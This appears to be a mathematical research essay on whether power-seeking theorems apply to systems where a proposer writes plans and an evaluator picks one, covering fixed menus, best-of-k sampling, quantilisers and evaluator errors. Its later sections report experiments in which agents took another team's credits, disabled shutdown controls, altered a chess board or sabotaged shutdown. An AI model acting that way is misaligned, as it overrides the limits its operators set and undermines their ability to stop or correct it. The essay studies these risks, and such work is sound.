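Turner and Tadepalli warn that it matters whether a procedure is retargetable over first moves or over final outcomes. Their example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every move except down leads to death. A procedure that scores the moves and picks the highest can be redirected from down to any of the other four, so it favours those four over down by at least four to one, and the player usually dies. A procedure that scores final outcomes goes down first under most scoring rules, because most final outcomes are available only to a living player.

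The researchers also analyse a choice among final outcomes in the same game. The agent decides which screen it wants to see after 1,000 steps and then follows a policy that produces it. The theorem gives a ratio of at least n to one in favour of leaving the first room, where n is the number of reachable screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't count the screens, but they argue that n is large because each combination of points, inventory and room makes a different screen.

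In this setting, even an agent that picks its final screen at random leaves the room more often than not, though one that pressed buttons at random probably wouldn't get out. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination, which requires being able to drive, and turning a steering wheel at random. With a proposer and an evaluator, the skill lies in the plans and in whoever carries them out. Even a careless choice by the evaluator can therefore start a competent effort to keep control of the resources, provided that the proposed plans would work.

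The researchers write that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". The same distinction applies to evaluators. An evaluator that predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome is retargetable over outcomes. An evaluator that scores the documents themselves, perhaps for brevity or for their resemblance to previously approved proposals, is retargetable over documents, and the count can differ. In the file with three wordings of H and one of each K plan, H still comes first under six of the 24 rules if the four scores are assigned to outcomes. If six different scores are assigned to the six documents, some wording of H comes first under exactly half of the 720 assignments (own calculation). The theorem holds in both cases, but keeping control has no advantage in the second.

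These proofs never use a second decision, so choosing only once doesn't by itself stop them from applying. But they take C as given and need swaps that map C onto itself. The proposer writes the evaluator's options, and it doesn't have to write three ways of keeping the resources for every way of handing them back.

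## What happens when the list of plans is fixed in advance?

Suppose someone writes the list of plans before anyone has settled the scoring rule, and never revises the list. For example, a finance department might print a form with a few options for any project that ends with money left over. The list then stays the same while the scores vary, so we can test the single-choice theorem by using the list as its option set C.

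### Counting the plans on the menu

Scores are *exchangeable* if every way of assigning the same scores to the outcomes is equally probable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes exchangeability, which he calls symmetry, to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Exchangeable scores need not be independent. If 9, 5, 4 and 2 are assigned at random to the four outcomes, the scores are exchangeable even though only one outcome can get the 9. When scores are exchangeable, every rule in an orbit is equally probable, so the share of the orbit's rules that have some property is also the probability that a rule from that orbit has it.

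Take a menu of m plans, k of which are K plans. Each plan leads with certainty to a different outcome, and no two outcomes have the same score. Exactly one plan has the highest score, and by exchangeability each plan has the same chance of being that one. Therefore

$$P(\text{a K plan wins})=\frac{k}{m}.$$

| Menu | Chance that a K plan wins (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| H, K1 | 1/2 |
| H, K1, K2 | 2/3 |
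| H, K1, K2, K3 | 3/4 |
| H1, H2, H3, K1 | 1/4 |

In the last row, H1, H2 and H3 each finish the task to a different design and then hand the resources back, so they have three different outcomes.

The formula leaves out uses of the resources that nobody proposed. If there were a thousand possible uses but the form listed only K1, K1 would still win half the time against H. An agent acting step by step would keep the resources under 1,000 of every 1,001 rules, because it could later choose any of the thousand uses (own calculation). The difference depends on K1 being a finished plan, since an entry such as "keep the money and decide later" would make the unlisted uses count again.

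Ties don't favor any plan if the evaluator breaks them at random. But suppose the evaluator only passes or fails each plan, each plan independently has a 50% chance of passing, and the evaluator picks whichever tied plan is listed first. If H is listed above K1, H loses only when it fails and K1 passes, so H wins three quarters of the time (own calculation).

### Why the theorem gives no three-to-one ratio for {H, K1}

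The environment still contains K1, K2 and K3, and that set contains three copies of {H}, but the theorem does not guarantee a three-to-one ratio for the menu {H, K1}. Turner and Tadepalli also require each swap to map the option set onto itself. Swapping H with K1 leaves the menu unchanged, while swapping H with K2 turns it into {K2, K1}. Only one of the three swaps qualifies, so the theorem guarantees no more than an even split. The count is 12 rules to 12 (own calculation).

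The proof requires that exchanging the scores of H and K2 turn every rule that favours H into one that favours a K plan. This fails when the evaluator can choose only from {H, K1}. Suppose H scores 9, K1 scores 2, K2 scores 5 and K3 scores 4. The evaluator selects H. After the exchange, H scores only 5, but the evaluator still selects it because K2 is not on the list. Of the 12 ways to assign these four scores that favour H on this menu, 8 still favour it after the exchange (own calculation).

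If the list contains K1 and three hand-back plans, all swaps among the listed outcomes are allowed, and the larger set is {H1, H2, H3}. The same theorem then guarantees at least three rules that favour handing back control for each rule that favours keeping it. The advantage goes to whichever kind of plan the author lists more often.

### What counts as a different outcome

If the evaluator scores outcomes, splitting a plan into several with more specific outcomes raises the chance that one of them wins, but listing the same plan again in other words does not. Suppose K1 uses the machines to make furniture. If the author replaces it with separate plans for tables and chairs, the chance that a K plan wins rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and with ten kinds of furniture it rises to 10/11 (own calculation). The author could equally well split H in this way.

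The split matters only if the scoring rule can give tables and chairs different scores. If the score doesn't depend on the kind of furniture, the two plans always tie and the chance stays at 1/2. Exchangeability over the finer list is a much stronger assumption than that the rule can tell tables from chairs. It treats the table and chair plans as no more alike, for scoring purposes, than the table plan and the plan to hand everything back. The principle of indifference in probability theory has the same long-standing problem, because it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

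### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses a similar freedom to argue against the theorems for Markov decision processes. He begins with an environment from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on its left, a room on its right or a shutdown state with no exit. Each room contains several states and shutdown is only one, so for most reward functions, entering a room is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

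Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a network where the agent can move between any two states but can never leave. Its states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of the options in either room. By the same theorem, for most reward functions and at any discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

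A Dreamland can be added to a fixed list just by writing more plans. For example, H could be replaced with nine plans that each hand back the resources and then let the system count sheep on an isolated machine, the first up to one hundred, the second up to two hundred, and so on. With K1, K2 and K3, that makes twelve outcomes, and the chance that a K plan wins falls from 3/4 to 1/4 (own calculation).

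Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can remove the danger simply by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, they can no longer use the number of states in a region to judge how likely an agent is to go there. The original conclusion about shutdown relied on that counting argument.

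Accepting Dreamland may weaken a defender's position less than Thorstad suggests, at least for agents acting step by step. An agent with enough resources could build its own Dreamland, so enlarging the one its designers offer also enlarges what the agent could do outside it. Designers would need to offer more than the agent could build for itself (own argument). This defence doesn't work when the list of plans is fixed, because a private Dreamland then counts only if somebody lists it.

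### Giving similar outcomes similar scores

The better reply is the one about similarity, for which Thorstad himself has considerable sympathy. An evaluator that gives a 9 to counting four hundred sheep is unlikely to give a 2 to counting five hundred. If all nine sheep plans get nearly the same score, they compete as if they were one plan. The result then depends on which outcomes the evaluator treats as alike (own calculation):

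| Scores for the twelve plans | Chance that a K plan wins |
|---|---|
| Twelve separate scores | 1/4 |
| One shared by the sheep plans, three separate for the K plans | 3/4 |
| Nine separate for the sheep plans, one shared by the K plans | 1/10 |
| One shared by each group | 1/2 |

If similar outcomes must get similar scores, as this reply assumes, the theorem gives no ratio for the twelve outcomes. Its proof swaps the score of one sheep plan with that of K1, which can leave four hundred sheep with a score of 2 and five hundred with a 9, and the reply doesn't allow such scores. The reply also conflicts with Tarsney's reason for assuming symmetry, because it claims to know something about the agent's goals.

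One can restore the symmetry by treating all the sheep plans as a single outcome and permuting the scores of the resulting four outcomes. But an evaluator that cares mainly about who controls the resources would also treat K1, K2 and K3 as a single outcome, which lowers the chance to 1/2. Anyone defending the 3/4 figure has to argue that the uses of the resources differ from one another about as much as each differs from handing them back. That seems plausible if one use is building a hospital and another is mining cryptocurrency, but it is an assumption about what evaluators value and can't be established by counting outcomes.

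Similarity can also be a matter of degree. Return to the four original plans, and let their scores follow normal distributions with the same mean and variance. H's score is independent of the others, and each pair of K scores has correlation ρ. Then (own calculation)

$$P(\text{H wins})=\frac18+\frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

In this model, the K plans' advantage shrinks gradually as they become more similar. A K plan wins 75% of the time when ρ is 0, 67% when ρ is 0.5 and 58% when ρ is 0.9, approaching 50% as ρ approaches 1.

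### Plans with uncertain results

The formula k/m assumes that every plan leads to its outcome with certainty. Few real plans do, and certainty is harder to achieve when outcomes are described in more detail. Tarsney notes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if outcomes are "individuated finely enough". The same is true of a furniture plan if its outcome includes the grain of every table.

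When plans are uncertain, counting them can give the wrong answer. Tarsney describes an agent that can go up or down, with these probabilities for three outcomes:

| Plan | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns "up" into the first "down" option, so going down offers a copy of "up" plus another plan. Yet the agent goes up whenever outcome 1 scores higher than outcome 2, which is half the time. The first "down" option lies exactly midway between the other two plans and is therefore dominated, so including it doesn't make the agent any more likely to go down.

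The spacing of the scores can also matter. In another of Tarsney's examples, applied here to four outcomes, each of the four plans in one set rules out a different outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Each of the four plans in a second set gives a different outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If three outcomes score 1 and one scores 0, the best plan in the first set rules out the bad outcome and has an expected score of 1, compared with 5/6 for the best plan in the second set. If one outcome scores 1 and three score 0, the best plan in the second set has an expected score of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the best plan in the first. The first set therefore always contains the best plan in one orbit, and the second always does in the other. Tarsney uses the example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict, from symmetry and his other minimal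 assumptions alone, which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

Exact copies are also rare among uncertain plans, because different failure rates break the similarity. In 2021, Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets for future work. Suppose plan H succeeds with probability 0.9 and plan K1 with probability 0.8. If either plan fails, the result is outcome L, in which the resources are wasted.

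When the plans are almost exact copies, the result is often the same as with exact copies. There are six ways to assign the scores 0, x and 1 to the outcomes H, K1 and L, where x is between 0 and 1. If x is between 1/9 and 8/9, each plan wins three times, just as it would with exact copies. If x is above 8/9, plan H wins four times, and if x is below 1/9, plan K1 does. Neither plan has the advantage in every orbit, but the split is uneven only when two of the scores are nearly equal. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.89, x would have to be above about 0.989 or below about 0.011 (own calculation).

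A more general version compares two sets of plans, A and B, when all scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the swap φ takes each plan in A to within a distance δ of some plan in B, where the distance adds up the absolute differences in probability. Replacing a plan with its near copy changes the expected score by at most δ/2. With V_A(u) and V_B(u) again standing for the best expected scores in A and B, the swap argument becomes (own calculation)

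$$V_B(\varphi u)-V_A(\varphi u)\;\ge\;V_A(u)-V_B(u)-\delta.$$

If A leads by more than δ under a rule u, then B leads after the swap. The argument can fail only for rules under which A leads by δ or less. If the list contains other plans, the swap must also leave those approximately unchanged.

Tarsney states that the probability of choosing one set of options over another varies continuously with the lotteries in those sets, but near-duplicates are an exception. Suppose one plan gives each of four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and four variants each shift a little probability towards a different outcome. Unless all four outcomes score the same, some variant beats the original, however small the shift, so the original is never chosen. With no shift, the five plans are identical, and an evaluator that breaks ties at random chooses the original a fifth of the time (own calculation). Continuity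 therefore requires that ties have probability zero. The jump is consistent with another of Tarsney's results, that a random agent almost surely chooses a set of lotteries that extends the alternative in every direction.

### What the theorem adds to reading the menu

The theorem can be true of a fixed list of plans without adding any information to the list. If five K plans and three hand-back plans have certain and distinct outcomes, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many rules favour the K plans as favour handing back. The list is enough to calculate the exact chance that a K plan is favoured, which is five in eight if the scores are exchangeable (own calculation).

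An observer can learn more from the theorem in a Markov decision process, because the environment determines how many outcomes each first move leaves open, and the observer may recognise a symmetry without being able to list all those outcomes. On a fixed menu, whoever wrote the menu sets those numbers. The theorem doesn't explain why the finance department's form offers the options it does, or predict what the next form will offer. As Thorstad separately objects, a count over permuted values also doesn't show what one actual agent values. Forecasting future menus requires an account of how the proposer writes them, including whether it draws plans at random or looks for ones that the evaluator will like.

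## What happens when plans are sampled without regard to the evaluator?

A language model sampled repeatedly for plans will write some kinds far more often than others. Suppose a proposer writes H in 97% of its drafts and K1, K2 and K3 in 1% each. It writes each draft independently, without access to the scores, and the evaluator selects the best of k drafts. The *base rate*, p, is the share of drafts that are power-gaining, here 0.03. Turner and Tadepalli's best-of-k result doesn't cover this case because it requires the proposer to draw every option equally often.

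### When every draft is different

Suppose first that the proposer is so inventive that no two drafts ever lead to the same outcome, and that the scores are exchangeable. If J of the k drafts are power-gaining, one of them wins with probability J/k, as on a fixed menu. On average J equals kp, so

$$P(\text{a power-gaining plan wins})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[J]}{k}=\frac{kp}{k}=p.$$

The winning draft therefore has a 3% chance of keeping the resources whether the evaluator reads one draft or a million (own calculation), although reading more drafts does raise the winner's score.

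### When drafts repeat

With only four outcomes, the drafts soon repeat. Ninety-seven drafts of H have the same score and compete as one plan, while a single draft of K2 is enough to put K2 on the menu. Let r be the number of K plans that score higher than H. Then H wins if it appears and none of those r plans does, which gives (own calculation)

$$P(\text{a K plan wins}\mid r)=1-(1-0.01r)^k+(0.03-0.01r)^k.$$

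The last term covers the rare menus that contain only K plans ranked below H. If the scores are exchangeable, H is equally likely to have any of the four ranks, so the overall chance is the average of four cases:

| Drafts (k) | H ranks first | H ranks second | H ranks third | H ranks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.263 | 0.135 |
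| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.634 | 0.867 | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.750 |

The average equals the base rate with one draft and rises towards 3/4 as the number of drafts grows, since three of the four outcomes the proposer can produce are K plans. Under the original scoring rule, where only K2 outscores H, the evaluator keeps the resources about one time in ten with ten drafts and nearly two times in three with a hundred.

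Repetition raises the average only because H repeats more than the K plans do. If the 97% consisted of 97 different hand-back plans at 1% each, all 100 outcomes would be equally likely to win, and the chance that a power-gaining plan wins would stay at 0.03 for every k. If instead H remains a single outcome and every power-gaining draft describes a new use of the resources, that chance is about 0.14 with ten drafts and 0.69 with a hundred, and it approaches 1 as k grows (own calculation).

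Removing duplicates can greatly increase how often a K plan wins. Suppose an assistant wants to show the evaluator two different plans, and keeps asking the proposer for drafts until it has them. The first draft is nearly always H, and the assistant then discards about 32 more copies of H, on average, before a K plan turns up. The evaluator sees only H and one K plan, and chooses the K plan half the time (own calculation). Using the base rate therefore requires counting the discarded drafts too.

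The uneven proposer also upsets the count of scoring rules. A rule favours the K plans if the evaluator is more likely to select one of them than to select H. For the 24 ways to assign four different scores, the count is (own calculation):

| Drafts (k) | Rules that favour the K plans | Rules that favour H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 0 | 24 |
| 23 to 34 | 6 | 18 |
| 35 to 68 | 12 | 12 |
| 69 or more | 18 | 6 |

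The three-to-one ratio returns only once the evaluator reads enough drafts for each K plan to have a better than even chance of appearing.

### A limit that holds for every scoring rule

The column where H ranks last is the worst case for the people who want the resources back. Any K plan then beats H, so the evaluator keeps the resources whenever at least one K plan appears among the drafts. The chance of this is

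$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which is about 0.26 for ten drafts and 0.95 for a hundred. No scoring rule can do worse, because an evaluator cannot select a plan that nobody has proposed. The same limit applies to an evaluator that chooses at random, makes mistakes or ignores the scores, provided it selects from the k drafts.

For small p the limit is close to kp, and kp is a valid limit even when the drafts are not independent, as long as each has probability p of being power-gaining. The limit is useful when k is well below 1/p. With a hundred independent drafts, p has to be about one in ten thousand or less to keep the chance of selecting a power-gaining draft under 1% whatever the scoring rule (own calculation).

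The risk accumulates over repeated selections. If the system makes ten separate selections from ten drafts each, the chance that at least one selected plan is power-gaining can reach 0.95, as it can for a single selection from a hundred drafts (own calculation). An open agency that revises its plans every week would therefore need to limit the total number of drafts it reads, not just the number it reads each week.

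### Quantilisers and the cost of selection

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a procedure with a similar guarantee. She was concerned that a maximiser ignores anything its scoring rule leaves out. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's post announcing her work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

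Taylor's *q-quantiliser* picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. Suppose the base distribution is the proposer's. Let D(a) be the probability that the proposer writes plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser selects it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Q(a) equals D(a)/q for a plan above the cutoff, zero for a plan below it, and a value in between for a plan that straddles it.

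The cost bound follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has measured it. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)c(a).$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most ten times that of carrying out one of the proposer's plans at random. If every K plan has a cost of 1 and H has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of selecting a K plan, and the bound becomes p/q.

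Best-of-k selects plan a with probability at most kD(a), because a must first appear among the k drafts. This is the quantiliser's bound, D(a)/q, with k in place of 1/q. With p = 0.03, the highest possible chance of selecting a power-gaining plan is 0.30 for a 0.1-quantiliser and 0.26 for best-of-ten (own calculation). The quantiliser's figure is higher because it gives the best plans the full probability allowed, D(a)/q, which maximises the expected score under that limit.

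Both guarantees depend on the proposer. In an earlier result, a quantiliser keeps the three-to-one ratio when its base distribution is uniform over the four plans. With the uneven proposer and q = 0.1, K plans make up at most 30% of the top tenth, so all 24 rules favour H (own calculation). The tenfold limit gives little protection if a third of the proposer's drafts are already dangerous.

Carey splits a plan's true value into the score the evaluator gives it and a hidden part the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and random drafts lose no more than some amount to it on average, a q-quantiliser loses at most 1/q times that amount on average. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, a limit on the average loss no longer gives this guarantee, because large hidden benefits in some drafts may have been offsetting large hidden harms in others, and selection can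 keep the harms and discard the benefits. Only imitation, which means picking a draft at random, then has a guarantee.

Carey's experiments were less favourable to quantilisers than the theory might suggest. He gave learning systems a flawed reward in three simulated games, along with recordings of people playing. In one game, a system rewarded for making a hopping robot lean forward learned to make it fall over. In all three games, quantilisers did better on the true objective than the systems that maximised the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

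A further weakness is that plans can cause harm in combination. Suppose two plans selected on different days are each harmless but together give the system control of a budget. If the proposer writes each in 1% of its drafts, two random drafts produce the pair once in 10,000 attempts. If each plan is instead selected from ten drafts, by evaluators that happen to rank those plans highest, the pair occurs about 91 times as often (own calculation). One such selection can raise a plan's probability at most tenfold, so two can raise the pair's probability at most a hundredfold.

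### How far the winner can depart from the drafts

The limit on each plan's probability also limits how much the distribution as a whole can change. Statisticians often measure this change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. Since no ratio exceeds k, the divergence is at most log k.

If all drafts have different scores, one can calculate it exactly. Let x be the winner's rank among all possible drafts, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-k gives x the density kx^(k−1), so the divergence is (own calculation)

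$$\int_0^1 kx^{k-1}\log\!\big(kx^{k-1}\big)\,dx=\log k-\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Selecting the best of ten drafts supplies about 2.0 bits, and selecting the best of a hundred supplies about 5.2. Raising the chance of a power-gaining plan from 3% to 100% takes log₂(1/0.03), or about 5.1 bits, which is close to what a hundred drafts supply.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds the same growth, about log k for large k, for a wider family of divergence measures. Doubling the number of drafts, k, adds at most about one bit of divergence, so the distribution changes slowly. But each doubling can almost double the chance of a rare plan, until that chance approaches its maximum.

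### When the evaluator makes mistakes

So far the scores have simply been the evaluator's preferences. Now suppose that people want the resources back and the evaluator's scores usually reflect that. It gives every draft of H a 5 and drafts of K plans a 2, except that it misreads a random one in ten K drafts and gives it a 9.

With one draft, the chance of selecting a K plan is the base rate, 0.030. With two drafts it falls to 0.007, because H usually appears and is selected. As the number of drafts grows, misread drafts become more likely to appear, and the chance rises back to 0.030 with ten drafts and to 0.26 with a hundred (own calculation).

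This reversal is well known in work on language models, where researchers generate many answers and let a reward model, trained to score answers, pick one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses it for problems with checkable answers. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if μ_c > μ_w. But if σ_w > σ_c, the very highest scores eventually belong to wrong answers. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

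$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Here, hand-back plans take the place of correct answers, and K plans take the place of wrong ones. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossover is at about 7 drafts if the means differ by 1, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2 (own calculation). Small changes in the evaluator's accuracy therefore greatly change how many drafts it can safely read. The formula does not include the base rate. If the proposer writes about 32 hand-back drafts for each K draft, the K plans have fewer chances to get an extreme score, so the crossover occurs at a larger number of drafts.

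The shape of the errors matters even when the evaluator judges both kinds of plan equally badly. Suppose that hand-back plans are truly better by a fixed amount and that every draft's score includes an independent error from the same distribution. As k grows, the winner's score becomes extreme, and the question is how often a draft with such a score is a K plan (own calculation, with p = 0.03):

| Distribution of errors | Chance that a K plan wins as k grows |
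|---|---|
| Normal | approaches 0 |
| Exponential, with a true advantage of twice the average error | approaches 0.004 |
| Power law | approaches 0.03 |

If errors are normally distributed, a better plan is much more likely to reach an extreme score, so the choice from a large sample reflects the evaluator's real preference. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, so huge errors are not especially rare. The winner is then usually the plan with the largest error in its favour, and the evaluator does no better than picking a draft at random. With heavy tails, a K plan's chance of winning exceeds the base rate only if the errors favour K plans, for instance because ambitious uses of money are harder to assess and the evaluator sometimes overrates them badly.

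*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* gives a fairly reassuring result for best-of-n, which picks the highest-reward draft out of n. If the reward's tails fall off at least as fast as exp(−(t/c)^θ), where a smaller θ allows heavier tails, the expected reward of the chosen draft grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where training changes the model itself and can drive up the measured reward without improving the real one. But the paper's assumption excludes power-law errors, and a bound on average reward does little to rule out a rare plan that causes great harm.

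One remedy is to follow the scores less strictly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares best-of-n with *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n drafts at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. In a constructed example with up to 80 drafts, the soft version reduced the loss of true reward from trusting the top score and remained competitive overall. For the choice between H and the K plans, softening moves the result back towards the base rate. This helps if the evaluator overrates K plans, but hurts if it correctly scores H higher, because some K plans that strict best-of-k would have rejected are then selected (own argument).

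### Measured rates

The closest recent measurement of how often real models propose power-gaining plans is of what agents do, not what they propose. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or saving a training run before a cost control ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown control. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the state of the computer after each run to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, and the researchers corrected two cases by hand.

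The table gives the observed rates and, as an illustration, the limit 1 − (1 − p)^10 that would apply if a proposer wrote power-gaining drafts at the same rate (last column own calculation):

| Models or condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate | Limit for ten drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 86 of 1,680 | 5.1% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 of 168 | 17.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 of 168 | 16.7% | 0.84 |
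| Eight other models together | 29 of 1,344 | 2.2% | 0.20 |
| Ordinary conditions, all models | 4 of 210 | 1.9% | 0.17 |
| Official route blocked, all models | 37 of 210 | 17.6% | 0.86 |

Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases. Applying the limit to an average rate overstates the average risk across tasks, because the limit flattens out as p rises, but it understates the risk on the worst tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. But even if all 168 runs were independent trials of one task, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate the limit for a hundred drafts is 0.83 (own calculation), so a test with a few hundred runs cannot show that a large best-of-k selection is safe.

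Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the overall rate of shortcuts, but blocking the official route raised it about ninefold. In one budget task where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. The base rate evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the task, so we can't assume that a rate measured in one setting holds in another.

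There are two reasons not to read these figures as values of p. First, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count some shortcuts that involve little power, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session. Second, in 74 of the 83 cases where the record of the run supported the label, the agent tried the official route first. A proposer writing a complete plan in advance wouldn't know that the route was blocked, although it could include the shortcut as a fallback.

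Other experiments have the same limitation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes agents that altered the board when playing chess against a strong program, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. It also describes models that sabotaged a shutdown command while working on maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis attributed much of the shutdown behaviour to ambiguous instructions. They also warn against comparing rates between studies that define the behaviour differently.

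In each of these experiments a single agent both decides and acts, so none of them measures a proposer separately from a selector. A direct test would ask a model for several thousand plans for the same task, carry out none of them, and have people label which ones keep control of resources, which would give p. An evaluator could then choose from random batches of 1, 10 and 100 of these plans, and the share of winners that gain power would show whether its scores favoured such plans.

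## What happens when the proposer searches for plans the evaluator will like?

A proposer *searches* when it uses the evaluator's scores, or a guess at them, to decide what to write next. It might read the scores of its earlier drafts before revising them, or its developers might train it on which of its past plans the evaluator selected. Writing a hundred drafts in private and submitting the best one is best-of-100 sampling rather than search, because the scores affect only which draft is submitted. The sampling limits still hold in that case, as long as one counts the discarded drafts.

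Repeated feedback can convey far more information than a single selection. The commenter who estimated that choosing one of four billion proposals conveys 32 bits also considered a proposer that writes two plans at a time and learns which one the evaluator prefers. After four billion plans, this proposer has received two billion bits, which it could use to write plans it would almost never have produced without that feedback.

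### Treating the two components as one procedure

The single-choice theorem requires the swaps to leave the option set unchanged, but they often change a menu written by a proposer. We can avoid this problem by treating the proposer and the evaluator as a single procedure. Let p(X | u) be the probability that the selected plan is in the set X when the evaluator uses scoring rule u. The menu doesn't appear in this expression because writing it is part of the procedure.

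Let s be a swap of H with one of the K plans, and suppose the combined procedure is label-symmetric, so that p(sX | su) = p(X | u). Turner and Tadepalli's proof for a fixed option set then also applies here. Suppose H is more likely than all the K plans together under a rule u. Exchanging the scores of H and K2 also exchanges their probabilities, so the K plans together are more likely than H under the new rule. The three possible swaps therefore give at least three rules that favour the K plans for each rule that favours H.

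Whether the combined procedure is label-symmetric depends mostly on the proposer. Let D(M | u) be the probability that it writes menu M when the evaluator uses rule u. If the evaluator treats relabelled menus alike, the whole procedure is label-symmetric whenever

$$D(sM\mid su)=D(M\mid u).$$

A proposer that ignores the scores has the same D for every rule, so the condition becomes D(sM) = D(M). With one draft per menu, the proposer meets this condition only if it writes H as often as each of K1, K2 and K3. The proposer that writes H 97% of the time is far from meeting it.

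A proposer that searches can meet the condition without being even-handed under any particular rule. Suppose it always finds the top-scoring plan. Under the original scores (5 for H, 2 for K1, 9 for K2 and 4 for K3), it submits K2 every time. If H and K2 exchange scores, it submits H every time. Swapping the scores therefore swaps the output, even though the proposer submits only one plan under each set of scores. This holds even if it starts every search from a draft of H, as long as it always reaches the top-scoring plan (own argument).

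Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that quantilisers with an uneven base distribution keep the n-to-one ratio if every option in the larger set is at least as likely under that distribution as every option in the smaller one. This would not help here, because our proposer has the opposite bias.

The search must also respond to the evaluator in use. Suppose developers trained a proposer to find plans that last year's evaluator would score highly, then stopped training it. If last year's evaluator scored K2 highest and the proposer now submits only K2, this year's evaluator selects K2 under all 24 scoring rules. If last year's evaluator scored H highest and the proposer submits only H, this year's evaluator selects H under all 24 (own calculation). Either way, the finished proposer ignores the current scores, although its training might have been easy to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli make the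 same distinction for learning agents, treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces.

### A search that succeeds only some of the time

Real searches often miss the top-scoring plan. Suppose the proposer finds it among the four plans with probability r. Otherwise, the proposer writes a single draft from its usual distribution, with a 97% chance of H and a 1% chance of each K plan. The evaluator sees only the plan the proposer submits.

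If some K plan ranks first, the selected plan is a K plan with probability r + 0.03(1 − r) and H with probability 0.97(1 − r). If H ranks first, a K plan gets through only when the search fails, with probability 0.03(1 − r). Averaging over the 24 scoring rules gives the following results (own calculation):

| Chance that the search succeeds (r) | Chance of a K plan when one ranks first | Chance of a K plan when H ranks first | Average over all rules | Rules that favour the K plans |
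|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.418 | 0.018 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.015 | 0.390 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.612 | 0.012 | 0.462 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.709 | 0.009 | 0.534 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 18 |

The number of rules that favour the K plans jumps from 0 to 18 when r passes 0.94/1.94, or about 0.485. The average chance of selecting a K plan rises steadily and passes one half only when r exceeds 0.47/0.72, or about 0.653. Between those two values, three quarters of the rules favour the K plans, yet the system hands the resources back more often than not because the remaining rules favour H more strongly. At r = 0.5, for example, the 18 rules that rank a K plan first lead to a K plan about half the time, while the six that rank H first lead to H almost every time.

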